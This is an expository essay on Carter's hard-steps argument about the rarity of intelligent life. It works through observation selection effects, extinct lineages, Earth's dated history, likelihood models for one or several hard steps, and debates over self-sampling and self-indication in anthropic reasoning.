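# Carter's hard-steps argument: selection effects, extinct lineages and the rarity of intelligent life

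## Background: one planet, one tree of life, two filters on the evidence

The hard-steps argument is an attempt to infer from the history of life on Earth how common intelligent life is elsewhere. The physicist Brandon Carter introduced it in *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution* (1983). He compared the time evolution took to produce people with the expected lifetime of the Sun and concluded that civilizations like ours are probably very rare, even if planets like ours are common. He explained this by proposing that intelligent observers can evolve only after one or more hard steps. A hard step is a necessary evolutionary step whose average waiting time is much longer than the time a planet stays habitable. An easy step is also necessary, but almost any habitable planet will complete it in time.

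Later authors listed candidates for the hard steps. In *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025) compared eight of these lists and chose the five most common candidates: the origin of life, oxygenic photosynthesis (which splits water and releases oxygen), the eukaryotic cell (the complex cell with a nucleus, found in animals, plants and fungi), animals, and *Homo sapiens*. Each seems to have appeared only once.

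To judge whether this history shows that intelligence is improbable, we have evidence of when the steps happened and how many times each one happened. All of it comes from one planet, where everything known to be alive today belongs to one family tree.

### Why Earth is biased evidence

Carter illustrated the difficulty with a barn from which wheat is disappearing. An investigator has two theories, that mice are taking most of it or that rats are, and finds them equally plausible. She sets a trap and catches a mouse. How much this supports the mouse theory depends on the trap. Suppose, for illustration, that nine in ten animals in the barn are mice if the mouse theory is right, and one in ten if the rat theory is right. If the trap can hold either animal, the probability that it catches a mouse first is 0.9 on the mouse theory and 0.1 on the rat theory, so the catch should move the odds from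 even to nine to one for the mouse theory. But if she has only an ordinary mousetrap, which cannot catch rats, the first catch will be a mouse on either theory, unless mice are so scarce that the trap stays empty, and catching one leaves the odds even.

The general rule here is Bayes' theorem. For rival theories A and B and evidence E it reads

$$\frac{P(A\mid E)}{P(B\mid E)}=\frac{P(E\mid A)}{P(E\mid B)}\times\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}.$$

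Carter argued that the probabilities in the middle fraction must account for S, the conditions under which anyone could have obtained the evidence, so the investigator needs $P(E\mid A,S)$ rather than $P(E\mid A)$. Experimenters routinely make this correction for their instruments. Carter asked them to make it for themselves too, since living organisms can exist only in certain places and at certain times.

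Let A be the theory that life is common on habitable planets and B the theory that it is rare. The evidence is that the one habitable planet we have examined closely has life on it. This doesn't favor either theory, because the first inhabited planet we examine must be our own, and the probability that it has life is 1 whether A or B is true. Finding life on a habitable planet picked at random would strongly support A, but Earth was not picked at random. Francis Crick, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, had made the same point in 1981 and suggested calling the mistake of counting Earth as evidence for A the "statistical fallacy". The same reasoning applies to every later step that observers need. For example, complex cells had to evolve here for us to exist, however rarely such cells evolve.

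A bias of this kind is called an observation selection effect, and it arises because only certain situations contain anyone to observe them. The weak anthropic principle is the rule that we should correct for it. Ellis (2011), in *Editorial note to “Large number coincidences and the anthropic principle in cosmology”*, traces the term to a talk that Carter gave in Cracow in 1973, at a meeting in honour of Copernicus. Carter thought that people since Copernicus had gone too far in assuming that our situation is typical in every respect. He said that our location, which includes our position in time, is "necessarily privileged to the extent of being compatible with our existence as observers".

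An older case illustrates the principle. In 1937 the physicist Paul Dirac noticed that the age of the universe, in the natural units of physics, roughly matches a number that depends on the strength of gravity. He proposed that gravity weakens over time, which would keep the two matched. Robert Dicke argued in 1961 that the match needs no new law. Physicists can exist only after some stars have burned out and supplied elements such as carbon, and while other stars are still burning. How long stars burn depends on the strength of gravity, so anyone able to notice the match will live at a time when it holds.

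Carter also proposed a strong anthropic principle, according to which the universe and its physical constants must allow observers at some stage. He defended it with much less conviction, and the hard-steps argument does not use it.

Carter called the weak principle's working rule "almost tautological", but forgetting it can still lead to wrong conclusions, just as someone who forgets that a mousetrap catches only mice may blame mice for damage done by another animal. A more serious disagreement is over what belongs in S. Carter treats our existence as a condition of the inquiry. Some philosophers hold that our existence is itself evidence, and that it favours theories on which there are more observers. If they are right, the fact that Earth has life does count as evidence. Carter saw no absolute line between conditions and evidence, and asked only that every relevant fact be included as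 one or the other.

Even on his strict reading, some facts still count as evidence after the correction. Our existence guarantees that each needed step happened on Earth at least once before now, but not that any step happened early or more than once.

### Clades, crowns and stems

Whether an evolutionary step happened twice depends on how the lineages involved are related. A clade is an ancestor and all its descendants, living and extinct. A lineage's sister lineage is its closest relative on the tree.

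Whales and their relatives are a convenient small example of an evolutionary tree. A species of land mammal that lived more than fifty million years ago split into two branches, one leading to hippopotamuses and the other to whales, so hippos are the sister lineage of whales. Side branches left the whale branch one after another, and all of them died out. An early one was *Pakicetus*, which walked on four legs, and a much later one was *Basilosaurus*, which lived wholly in the sea and had tiny hind limbs. The main branch then split into toothed whales and baleen whales, both of which have living members.

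The crown group consists of the last common ancestor of a group's living members and all of that ancestor's descendants. *Relationships of Cetacea (Artiodactyla) Among Mammals* (2009) adopts a definition in which the whale crown group is the last common ancestor of the bottlenose dolphin and the bowhead whale, plus all its descendants. *Pakicetus* and *Basilosaurus* fall outside it because they are stem lineages, extinct relatives that branched off earlier.

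Without fossils, a zoologist could only compare living hippos with living whales, which have flukes, flippers and no visible hind legs. She could not tell in what order whales had acquired these features, or how many extinct lineages had shared some of them. She could still be sure that stem lineages had existed, because branching and extinction happen all over the tree of life. *Stem Life* (2024) applies the same inference to the beginnings of life.

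For the early steps, the zoologist's predicament is close to the real one. LUCA, the last common ancestor of all living organisms, and LECA, the last common ancestor of all living eukaryotes, each founded a crown group. Neither was necessarily the first of its kind or the only kind alive at the time. The eukaryotic cell came from a merger between a bacterium, which became the mitochondrion, and a host cell from the archaea, a group of single-celled organisms without nuclei. Kay, Spang and colleagues (2025), in *Dated gene duplications elucidate the evolutionary assembly of eukaryotes*, place the host's closest living relatives among the Asgard archaea. They estimate that the host's line split from these relatives 3.05 to 2.79 billion years ago and that LECA lived 1.80 to 1.67 billion years ago. More than a billion years separate the two events, and no known living lineage represents the steps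 in between. If biologists discover a closer living relative among the archaea, the stem will become shorter.

### A dated outline of Earth's history

In round figures the history runs as follows.

| Event | Approximate date |
|---|---|
| Earth forms | 4.5 billion years ago |
| Oceans exist | before 4 billion years ago, perhaps by 4.4 |
| Abundant evidence of life begins | 3.5 billion years ago |
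| Oxygenic photosynthesis appears | 3.2 to 2.8 billion years ago, perhaps earlier |
| Great Oxidation | 2.4 to 2.2 billion years ago |
| Oldest uncontested eukaryote fossils | 1.75 billion years ago |
| Oldest widely accepted animal fossils | a little under 600 million years ago |
| Oldest fossils of *Homo sapiens* | about 300,000 years ago |
| Land plants die out | 1 to 1.9 billion years from now |
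| Sun becomes a red giant | 5 billion years from now |

Dates for past events come from two methods that often disagree. A fossil or a chemical trace in a rock gives the latest possible date for a lineage's origin, since the lineage must be at least as old as its oldest remains. A molecular clock uses the genetic differences between lineages to estimate when they split, with fossils to set the rate of change. Clocks tend to give earlier dates, with wide margins of error.

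The oldest known rock is 4.03 billion years old (*Contemporaneous mobile- and stagnant-lid tectonics on the Hadean Earth*, 2026). Evidence for the first oceans therefore comes from zircons, durable crystals that outlasted the rocks they grew in. Their oxygen isotopes suggest surface water by 4.4 billion years ago, according to *Setting the geological scene for the origin of life* (2023), though later studies question the dating. In computer models, the first ocean often condenses within a few million years of the planet's molten stage, but this timing depends strongly on the assumed atmosphere (*The Emergence of an Urable Earth*, 2026). Mills and colleagues place the start of habitable conditions between 4.5 and 3.9 billion years ago.

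*What the earliest evidence for life tells us about the early evolution* (Westall, 2025) reports abundant traces of life from 3.48 billion years ago and tenuous ones from 3.8 to 3.7 billion years ago. Carbon inside a 4.1-billion-year-old zircon has an isotope ratio typical of organisms, but non-living chemistry can produce the same ratio. A recent molecular clock estimate dates the last universal common ancestor (LUCA) to between 4.33 and 4.09 billion years ago. The older end of that range is uncomfortably close to the collision that formed the Moon, if a new estimate of 4.36 billion years ago is right. Older estimates put the collision at about 4.51 billion years ago.

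Oxygenic photosynthesis is harder to date. Westall interprets most of the geological evidence as pointing to 3.2 to 2.8 billion years ago, while some molecular clocks give dates of 3.5 billion years ago or earlier. Traces of oxygen in older rocks are not conclusive, because ultraviolet light can also produce oxygen by splitting water. Oxygenic photosynthesis must have evolved by the Great Oxidation, when free oxygen became a permanent part of the atmosphere. Donoghue, Lenton and colleagues (2025), in *Chance and purpose in the evolution of biospheres*, date this event to 2.4 to 2.2 billion years ago. Despite the event's name, the threshold that marks it is only a hundred-thousandth of today's oxygen level, according to Mills and colleagues.

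The oldest uncontested eukaryote fossils come from northern Australia. *A diverse Palaeoproterozoic microbial ecosystem implies early eukaryogenesis* (Javaux, 2025) dates them to 1.78 to 1.73 billion years ago, more than 100 million years before the previous record. Whether they belong to the crown group is uncertain. The first undisputed crown-group fossil, a red alga, is only 1.05 billion years old. *Environmental phylogenetics supports a steady diversification of crown eukaryotes* (Sandin, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) estimates from genes that the last eukaryotic common ancestor (LECA) lived about 1.775 billion years ago, or 2.05 billion years ago if one disputed fossil is counted as a red alga. The problem is milder for animals, though many molecular clocks still place their origin 100 million years or more before their first accepted fossils. For humans the uncertainty is tens of thousands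 of years, which is negligible on this scale.

The end of the biosphere is the least certain date. As the Sun slowly brightens and Earth warms, rain weathers rocks faster and draws carbon dioxide out of the air, so plants may eventually starve. If weathering responds only weakly to temperature, they overheat instead. In a 1982 model, plants lasted only another 100 million years, but most later estimates are about a billion. Haqq-Misra and Wolf (2026), in *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere*, used a three-dimensional climate model and found that plants would starve in 1.35 to 1.84 billion years, depending on how little carbon dioxide the hardiest can live on, or overheat in 1.68 to 1.87 billion. Zhu, Graham and Abbot (2025), in *Seafloor Weathering and Stochastic Outgassing Unlikely to Significantly Shorten the Future Lifespan*, tested whether chemical reactions on the sea floor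 and erratic volcanoes would bring the end forward, and still found a lifespan of more than a billion years likely.

Earth's habitable window is the time during which it can support a given kind of life, so its length depends on which kind is meant. The window is between 5 and 6.5 billion years long if observers need land plants, and about 10 billion if, as Carter assumed, conditions stay favourable for as long as the Sun burns steadily.

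### Two filters

Two filters act on this evidence. The first is an observer filter on planets. Observers exist only where every needed step succeeded, so a planet where some step failed has nobody to record the failure. There is also a survival filter on lineages, because most die out and biologists see mainly the survivors, along with a thin sample of fossils. Budd and Mann (2018), in *History is written by the victors*, liken this second bias to the weak anthropic principle, since every living clade has, by definition, survived. In their worked example, only 2.1 percent of clades lasted 500 million years.

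The comparison between the two filters is fair, but they are distinct. If a visitor from another star picked Earth at random from a catalogue of habitable planets, the observer filter would not affect her, and finding life here would be good evidence that life is common. The survival filter would affect her as much as it does us, because the lost lineages would be lost to her too. A perfect fossil record, with every organism that ever lived, would remove the survival filter but not the observer filter.

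The two filters also mislead in opposite directions. The observer filter hides failures, so anyone who forgets it will think the steps are easier than they are. If several lineages made the same transition and all but one died out, it will look as though it happened once, so anyone who forgets the survival filter may think the transition is harder than it is.

Both filters can affect the evidence for the same claim, such as the claim that complex cells arose on Earth exactly once. We are made of complex cells, so they must have arisen at least once. The inference that they arose only once rests on a single surviving clade and some ambiguous fossils. Several origins followed by extinction could have left the same remains, though this doesn't show that there were several. A second origin would have been informative because our existence does not require one, but a small second clade would have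 been prone to extinction.

The observer filter also affects the evidence about survival in one case, our own line of descent. That line had to continue unbroken for some four billion years for us to exist, so its survival is poor evidence of how likely such lines usually are to survive.

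## Carter's inference from two matching timescales

Our existence guarantees that evolution produced observers on Earth, but not when. The date of our arrival can therefore still count as evidence after we correct for observation selection, and Carter based his 1983 argument on that date.

### The argument

Carter compared two timescales. Evolution took about 4 billion years from Earth's formation to produce a scientific civilization, and the Sun will burn hydrogen steadily for about 10 billion years in all, so we appeared not quite halfway through the Sun's life. He thought this agreement more remarkable than the one that had impressed Dirac, because Dirac's numbers match only in order of magnitude, while these differ by a factor of about two.

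The argument treats the two timescales as independent, and nothing obvious connects them. Evolution is slow because living things are complicated, while stars burn slowly because gravity is weak. *Galactic Punctuated Equilibrium* (2009) calls independence the argument's crucial assumption, without which it fails. The timescales might not be independent if, for example, slow changes in Earth's environment set the pace of evolution.

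Nobody knows how long evolution would take on average to produce a civilization like ours on planets like Earth if they stayed habitable forever. Here $\bar t$ is this average, $t_e$ is the time evolution actually took on Earth, and $\tau_0$ is the Sun's lifetime.

Carter concluded that we can't even roughly predict $\bar t$, the time evolution usually takes to produce a civilization, from biology. He estimated that an advantage of only about 1 percent per generation could bring about major changes in a population like ours within a few thousand generations, or less than 100,000 years. Evolution on Earth therefore took tens of thousands of times longer than it would have under strong, steady selection towards humans. Selection instead favours whatever helps organisms under local conditions, which keep changing, partly because other species are changing too, so $\bar t$ is largely a matter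 of chance.

That leaves three cases:

- Evolution is *fast*: $\bar t$ is much shorter than $\tau_0$.
- Evolution is *matched* to the Sun: $\bar t$ and $\tau_0$ are of similar size.
- Evolution is *slow*: $\bar t$ is much longer than $\tau_0$.

Before looking at the evidence, Carter set aside the case in which $\bar t$ is close to the Sun's lifetime. The two timescales are unrelated, so if $\bar t$ could be a million years or a million billion, a match would be a coincidence. He would reconsider this case only if convincing evidence turned up against both of the others.

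The evidence counts against the case in which evolution typically produces observers quickly. If it typically needed 100 million years, most observers would orbit a young star. The Sun is middle-aged, and Carter could think of no particular reason why we should have arrived so late.

Our date of arrival fits the slow case once we account for observation selection. Suppose evolution typically needs a thousand times the lifetime of the Sun to produce observers. Nearly every planet then runs out of time, and observers exist only on the few where evolution happened to finish early enough. All observers must therefore find that evolution on their planet finished within their star's lifetime. They have no reason to expect that it finished with a huge margin, because that would take still more luck. They should expect an arrival time comparable to the star's lifetime, as on Earth, where evolution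 took less than half the lifetime of the Sun. Without this selection effect, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom points out in *The Self-Sampling Assumption in Science*, our date of arrival would have counted against the slow case as much as against the fast one.

Carter concluded that $\bar t$ is much longer than $\tau_0$, and therefore that the path to a civilization includes at least one hard step. Civilizations like ours would then be exceedingly rare, even if places as favourable as Earth are common. He admitted that an argument from probabilities could not be conclusive, but he thought his was rather strong.

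### A test with one step

We can use a model to find out how much of this conclusion comes from the evidence and how much from Carter's prior assumptions. In the model, only one step takes appreciable time, and observers appear as soon as it is complete.

Suppose the step happens at random at a constant rate, and let $r$ be the average number of times it would happen in one habitable window. The average wait is then $1/r$ windows. Let $x$ be the fraction of the window that has passed when the step first happens. If it first happens 4.5 billion years into a 10-billion-year window, $x$ is 0.45.

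The chance that a planet is still waiting at $x$ is $e^{-rx}$, so the probability density for the step happening at $x$ is $re^{-rx}$. Many planets may never complete the step, and the chance of completing it at all within the window is $1-e^{-r}$. Since only the successful planets have observers, we divide by that chance:

$$L(r)=\frac{r\,e^{-rx}}{1-e^{-r}}.$$

This is the relative likelihood of our arrival date for each value of $r$, given that observers exist.

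| $r$ | Average wait in a 10-billion-year window | Case | Relative likelihood at $x=0.45$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 10 trillion years | slow | 1.0 |
| 1 | 10 billion years | matched | 1.01 |
| 2.2 | 4.5 billion years | matched | 0.92 |
| 10 | 1 billion years | fast | 0.11 |
| 30 | 330 million years | fast | 0.00004 |

A fast step fits the evidence poorly, as Carter said it would. If the average wait is 330 million years, the chance that the step still hasn't happened after 4.5 billion years is about one in a million. An average wait of a billion years fits better, and the evidence favours a slow step over it by only about nine to one.

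Between the slow and matched cases there is almost nothing to choose. If the step is very slow, then on the few planets where it happens it is about equally likely to happen at any point in the window, so 0.45 is an ordinary result. If the average wait is 10 billion years, 0.45 is an ordinary result too. (Several slow steps instead of one would push the expected arrival towards the end of the window.)

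The comparison changes a little if Earth's window is shorter than the Sun's lifetime. For a window of about 5.6 billion years, $x$ is 0.8, and the likelihood for $r=10$ falls from 0.11 to about 0.003. The likelihood for $r=2.2$ falls to 0.43, so a short window is also mild evidence against the matched case, though far from enough to exclude it.

The slow case is therefore more probable than the matched one only because Carter judged at the start that a match would be a coincidence. In Bayesian terms this judgement is a prior, the probability we give a theory before seeing the evidence. He never wrote one down, but we can easily make one up that fits his reasoning. Suppose $r$ could lie anywhere from $10^{-10}$ to $10^{10}$, with the same probability for each power of ten, and we count values between 0.1 and 10 as matched. Before the evidence, the fast and slow cases each have a 45 percent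 chance and the matched case has 10 percent. After it, the slow case has about 84 percent, the matched case 16 percent, and the fast case about a tenth of a percent.

Suppose someone is more confident about $r$ and allows it to range only from 0.001 to 1,000. The same evidence then gives the slow case a probability of 54 percent and the matched case 46 percent. Carter's conclusion therefore depends on our being uncertain about $\bar t$ over many orders of magnitude. That much uncertainty seems right for steps nobody can model, but it means his conclusion partly reflects how little we know.

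The argument for hard steps depends on anthropic reasoning. Without the division by $1-e^{-r}$, the likelihood of the slow step in the first row would be 0.001 instead of 1.0, and the argument would fail. *Galactic Punctuated Equilibrium* cites Patrick Wilson, who held in 1994 that anthropic reasoning plays a very minor, almost trivial part. It may be trivial in the sense that nobody could deny that observers exist only where evolution succeeded, but its effect on the numbers isn't minor.

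### Is our existence evidence?

Some philosophers would reject that division because it treats our existence as a condition of the inquiry, so that a theory is not considered less probable for making observers rare. Whether this is right depends on how we should reason from our own existence, and there are two well-known proposals.

The *self-sampling assumption* is that you should reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers in your reference class, the group you count as your peers. If 90 percent of them live near middle-aged stars, you should have expected with 90 percent confidence to do so too. Bostrom argues that Carter's reasoning needs something like this, because in a large enough universe life evolves quickly on some planets and slowly on others, and some principle has to connect these different histories with the one we observe. Carter's later paper *Five or six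 step scenario for evolution?* (2007) similarly describes the anthropic principle as the idea that we should think of ourselves as a random sample of comparable observers at all places and times. Self-sampling gives the formula in the table, assuming that inhabited planets have similar numbers of observers.

The *self-indication assumption* is the principle that you should treat your own existence as evidence that there are many observers. If two theories are otherwise equally plausible but one implies twice as many observers, then on this assumption you should think that one twice as likely. Supporters of the assumption usually combine it with self-sampling, and LessWrong's *Self-Indication Assumption* uses the name for the combination.

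The effect on Carter's argument is drastic. For a fixed number of planets, the expected number of inhabited ones is proportional to $1-e^{-r}$, so self-indication multiplies the likelihood by exactly the factor that we had divided out:

$$\frac{r\,e^{-rx}}{1-e^{-r}}\times(1-e^{-r})=r\,e^{-rx}.$$

This is largest at $r=1/x$, or about 2.2. It is 0.82 at $r=2.2$ and 0.001 at $r=0.001$, so the evidence now favours the matched case over that slow step by about 800 to one. With the broad prior used above, the matched case has a probability of 94 percent and the slow case 4 percent. Extending the prior to smaller values of $r$ wouldn't make the slow case likely, because such values imply almost no observers and so get almost no weight.

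An $r$ of 2.2 also means an average wait of 4.5 billion years, the time evolution took on Earth. Self-indication would justify the assumption that evolution normally takes about that long, which Carter had complained that science fiction writers make without justification.

The fast case still fits poorly, at only about 1 percent. So whether or not our existence counts as evidence, we can be fairly confident that evolution to our stage doesn't usually take just a few hundred million years, as long as nothing outside biology held it back on Earth.

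### The presumptuous philosopher

The best-known objection to self-indication is a story that Bostrom tells in *Anthropic Bias*. Physicists have narrowed the search for a final theory to two candidates. Both describe a finite universe, but one implies a trillion trillion observers and the other a trillion times as many. The physicists are about to run a simple experiment to decide between them when a philosopher tells them not to bother, because the theory with more observers is already about a trillion times more likely. Most people feel that the philosopher has gone wrong.

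If we applied the same reasoning to a hard step and gave $r=2.2$ and $r=10^{-10}$ equal prior probability, we would conclude, before examining any other planet, that $r=2.2$ is about eight billion times more probable.

Bostrom argues that you are a sample from the observers who actually exist, not from all those who might have existed. He imagines a messenger who picks a possible observer at random and reports whether that observer exists. A report that the observer does exist would be good evidence for a populous universe, because the messenger might have reported the opposite. But nobody could ever learn that they themselves don't exist. On this view, your existence is evidence only against theories on which there would probably be no observers at all.

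The physicist Ken Olum disagrees with this verdict in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*. He thinks the philosopher is correct, as long as the two theories were about equally likely before anyone considered the number of observers. Someone could invent a crazy theory on which each planet has an enormous number of copies on "other planes", but such a theory would start with a probability small enough to cancel the advantage of its large population.

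One attraction of self-indication is that it blocks the doomsday argument, which applies self-sampling to the order in which humans are born and concludes that humanity will probably die out sooner than we would otherwise think. *Is Many Likelier than Few?* finds no compelling reason to accept self-indication apart from this, and regards the presumptuous philosopher as a serious problem for it.

Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, gets nearly the same results as self-indication from a principle that seems much less contentious. He thinks you should condition on the fact that someone, somewhere, has exactly your memories, including the trivial ones, but not on the further fact that this person is you. The method needs no reference class. If people are common, there are more chances for one of them to have your memories, so your existence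 again favours theories on which people are common. For the one-step model, the method again gives $re^{-rx}$.

Neal also thinks that Bostrom's story can represent two problems, which may have different answers. In the first, the theories disagree about the size of the universe. Neal draws no clear conclusion about this problem because he doubts that anyone has a sensible prior for the universe's size. In the second, the theories agree about the size of the universe but disagree about how densely observers populate it. The question of hard steps is of the second kind because it concerns how often evolution succeeds on a given number of planets. Neal thinks the philosopher's reasoning is right for problems of this kind.

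He argues for this with a thought experiment. Suppose that about a dozen intelligent beings, made of plasma and magnetic fields, live in the atmosphere of every star, whatever happens on its planets. The ones in our Sun discover that there are people on Earth. They would have existed whether or not Earth had people, so for them Earth is an ordinary sample, and the discovery is evidence that planets with people are common. They then start talking to us, and we pool our astronomical data. Should they still believe that people are common while we, with the same data, say that our existence is no evidence either way?

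Someone who accepts only self-sampling can restore agreement by putting humans and star-beings into one reference class. But Neal shows that our conclusions about planets then depend on the number of star-beings, which seems irrelevant. Bostrom's point about the messenger still offers a reply, because the star-beings could have looked at Earth and found nobody, whereas we couldn't have.

Neal's method has trouble with very large universes. If the universe is infinite, somebody with exactly your memories is certain to exist on almost any theory, so your memories are no longer evidence for one theory over another. He recommends ignoring the problem for now. *Anthropics*, a forum post, adds that the method is inconsistent over time when there are identical copies of you, because the probability you expect to hold later can differ from the one you hold today.

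### Conditioning on being the one who asks

Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, propose a method they call full indexical conditioning. The evidence is that a particular observer, Alice, exists with all her memories, and also that Alice is the one doing the reasoning, a fact Neal leaves out. They treat Alice as if she had been drawn from all the observers there are, and compare this to a program that simulates a universe. If no beings arise, the program prints that there were none. Otherwise, it picks one at random and prints that being's details.

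Suppose there are $M$ observers, and each has a tiny chance $\epsilon$ of matching Alice in every detail. The probability that Alice exists is about $\epsilon M$, and if she exists, the probability that she is the one drawn is $1/M$. The product is about $\epsilon$ for any $M$ of at least one, and zero if $M$ is zero. Alice therefore learns from her existence only that there is at least one observer.

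For a step that could happen on any of $N$ planets, the probability that it happens on at least one is $1-e^{-Nr}$, and the full likelihood is

$$(1-e^{-Nr})\times\frac{r\,e^{-rx}}{1-e^{-r}}.$$

Brewer and colleagues derived this for the origin of life, but the same expression works for any single step. The new factor is close to 1 unless $r$ is smaller than about $1/N$, so our existence rules out only theories on which there would probably be no observers anywhere. With the million planets that Brewer and colleagues use for illustration and the earlier broad prior, the slow case has a probability of 75 percent and the matched case 24 percent. The real number of planets is probably far larger. Feoli and Rampone, in *Is the Strong Anthropic Principle Too Weak?*, put the number of Earth-like planets at about $10^{13}$. With that many, the new factor makes no difference anywhere in the prior,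 and the slow case returns to 84 percent.

They also object that Neal's method draws too strong a conclusion from too little evidence. They imagine Alice, who spends her life in a jail cell and knows only that she exists. If she begins with a prior that gives equal weight to each power of ten for the chance that life arises on a habitable planet, Neal's method would make her 99.9 percent sure that life arises on more than one such planet in a thousand.

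Their derivation doesn't settle the dispute, because Neal rejects the draw from actual observers. Bostrom's diagnosis of the presumptuous philosopher relies on the same draw. They do give a reason to worry less about the reference class, which Neal had called arbitrary. Enlarging the class in their examples doesn't change the conclusions about the original question, although they leave a formal proof for later. They also assume that every inhabited planet has the same population. If we accept the draw, Carter's argument survives, and how strongly it supports hard steps depends on how wide a prior we allow. If we reject it and count our existence as evidence for a crowded universe, the timing of evolution on Earth points instead to a process that takes a few billion years and often succeeds.

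### The Fermi paradox and the Great Filter

The Fermi paradox is the conflict between the apparent opportunities for intelligent life in our galaxy and the absence of any sign of it. Neal estimates that a species spreading at 1 percent of the speed of light could reach most of the galaxy in around 10 million years. According to *How Special Is the Solar System?* (2018), this absence and Carter's argument have helped persuade a few researchers that intelligent life is exceedingly rare in the Milky Way. The economist Robin Hanson gave the name Great Filter to whatever stops nearly all lifeless matter from becoming a civilization that visibly spreads through space. If there are hard steps in our past, much of the filter may be behind us, and the absence of other civilizations needn't worry us. If the past steps were easy, more of the filter probably lies ahead. Neal's method slightly favors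 this gloomier reading, since we exist and have met nobody. In his model, if the chance that a civilization avoids destroying itself averages 0.111 beforehand, it falls to between 0.089 and 0.097, depending on how much opportunity other species had to reach us. Carter's argument could explain why we see no one else only if the hard steps are hard enough, and the timing gives no upper limit on the average wait. With $r=0.001$, a billion habitable planets would still produce about a million civilizations. Carter himself thought that, with a single hard step, an average wait of more than ten billion solar lifetimes would be enough to leave us alone in the galaxy.

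## The mathematics of rare steps in a limited time

The one-step model assumes a single hard step, so it can't be used to estimate how many there were. Carter worked out the case of several steps in the same 1983 paper, and Robin Hanson extended his analysis in 1998. If every step is hard, the date when observers arrive depends on the number of steps but not on how hard each one was.

### The power law

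Suppose observers need $n$ steps that must happen in a fixed order. Once the previous step is complete, step $i$ happens at a constant average rate $\lambda_i$, so its average wait is $1/\lambda_i$. The planet stays habitable for a time $T$ that is much shorter than every average wait.

The probability density for step $i$ taking a time $t_i$ is $\lambda_i e^{-\lambda_i t_i}$. On a planet that succeeds, $t_i$ must be shorter than $T$. Since $\lambda_i T$ is tiny, the exponential is almost exactly 1, and the density is approximately $\lambda_i$ for any such $t_i$. A step with an average wait of a trillion years is about as likely to happen in the billionth year as in the first.

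Multiplying the densities together gives $\lambda_1\lambda_2\cdots\lambda_n$ for the whole sequence, and this is the same for every way of dividing up the time. To get the probability that all the steps are complete by time $t$, we multiply by the volume of all the combinations of durations that add up to less than $t$. For two steps these combinations fill a triangle of area $t^2/2$, for three steps a pyramid of volume $t^3/6$, and for $n$ steps the volume is $t^n/n!$. So

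$$P(t)\approx\lambda_1\lambda_2\cdots\lambda_n\,\frac{t^n}{n!}.$$

The chance of completing $n$ hard steps rises as the $n$th power of the time available. If observers need four hard steps, a planet that stays habitable twice as long is 16 times as likely to produce them.

We can only observe a planet where all the steps happened within the window, so we divide by $P(T)$:

$$\frac{P(t)}{P(T)}=\left(\frac{t}{T}\right)^n.$$

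The rates of the hard steps cancel out of the distribution of their dates on successful planets. Making one step a thousand times harder makes success a thousand times rarer, but it removes the same proportion of successful histories whether the step came early or late, so the dates on the remaining planets follow the same pattern as before.

The expression $(t/T)^n$ is also the probability that $n$ points, each placed at random on a line of length $T$, all land before $t$. The dates of hard steps behave exactly like such points, with the earliest point as step 1, the next as step 2 and so on. The points cut the line into $n+1$ pieces. Nothing distinguishes one piece from another, so each has an average length of $T/(n+1)$, and the expected date of step $r$ is

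$$\frac{rT}{n+1}.$$

With five hard steps in a window of 6 billion years, the expected dates are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 billion years after the window opens. The time left after the last step is on average as long as the gap between consecutive steps.

### Five locks in one hour

*The Great Filter* (Hanson, 1998) illustrates this with a person who has one hour to open five combination locks in turn by trial and error. The locks have one, two, three, four and five dials, with ten numbers on each dial, so each lock takes ten times as long as the one before. Only about one in 10,000 attempts succeeds, and Hanson worked out how the successful attempts divide the hour among the locks.

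| Lock | Average time with no limit | Average time in successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| One dial | 36 seconds | 35 seconds |
| Two dials | 6 minutes | 4.5 minutes |
| Three dials | 1 hour | 12 minutes |
| Four dials | 10 hours | 14 minutes |
| Five dials | 100 hours | 14 minutes |
| Time left over | | 14 minutes |

The easy locks take about their usual time. The two hardest locks take equally long, although one is ten times harder than the other. Someone who knew only how long a successful picker spent on each of them could not tell which was harder.

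These are averages over many successful attempts, and individual times vary widely. The standard deviation of each duration is at least 76 percent of its mean, according to Hanson. A reader of his blog, Overcoming Bias, pointed out that his simulations had the same wide spread, and that we would have to sample many worlds to see the uniformity.

With five hard steps in 5.6 billion years on Earth, the six gaps average about 930 million years. But any given gap has a 24 percent chance of being shorter than 300 million years, and the chance that at least one of the six is that short is 86 percent. Unevenly spaced steps are therefore not strong evidence against the model, and evenly spaced steps support it only weakly.

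Overcoming Bias' *Life Without Hard Steps?* compares the model to a standard 1950s model of cancer, in which a tumour appears only after a cell has gone through several rare changes, so the risk rises as a power of age. Doctors can estimate the number of changes from the ages of thousands of patients, but we have only one planet with observers from which to estimate the number of hard steps.

### Estimating the number of steps

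Let $x$ be the fraction of the window that had passed when observers arrived. The probability that the last of $n$ hard steps happened before $x$ is $x^n$, so the probability density at $x$ is

$$L(n)=n\,x^{n-1}.$$

This is the likelihood of our arrival date if there were $n$ hard steps. Its logarithm is $\ln n+(n-1)\ln x$, which has a slope of $1/n+\ln x$, so the likelihood is highest at

$$n=-\frac{1}{\ln x}.$$

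The table gives the result for three values of $x$, assuming that 4.5 billion years have passed. The range in the last column excludes any number of steps with less than a 2.5 percent chance of finishing as early as ours did.

| $x$ | Window (billion years) | Best estimate | Likelihood of 1 step | 3 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 10 | 1.3 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 1 to 4 |
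| 0.71 | 6.3 | 2.9 | 1.00 | 1.51 | 1.27 | 0.46 | 1 to 10 |
| 0.80 | 5.6 | 4.5 | 1.00 | 1.92 | 2.05 | 1.34 | 1 to 16 |

We can't count the hard steps with any confidence from our arrival date alone. For the shortest window, the best estimate is four or five steps, but a single step is still half as likely, and twelve steps are about as likely as one.

Published estimates also differ because authors use different methods. Many choose the $n$ for which the expected arrival date, $n/(n+1)$, equals our own. This gives $n=x/(1-x)$, or 0.8, 2.4 and 4.0 for the three windows. The differences between the methods' results are small compared with the width of the ranges.

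### How the estimates changed with the window

In 1983, Carter assumed a 10-billion-year window and concluded that there were one or two hard steps. He thought three or more quickly became difficult to reconcile with so much time remaining. By the likelihoods above, this limit is a bit too strict, since three steps are 61 percent as likely as one, though six are only 11 percent as likely.

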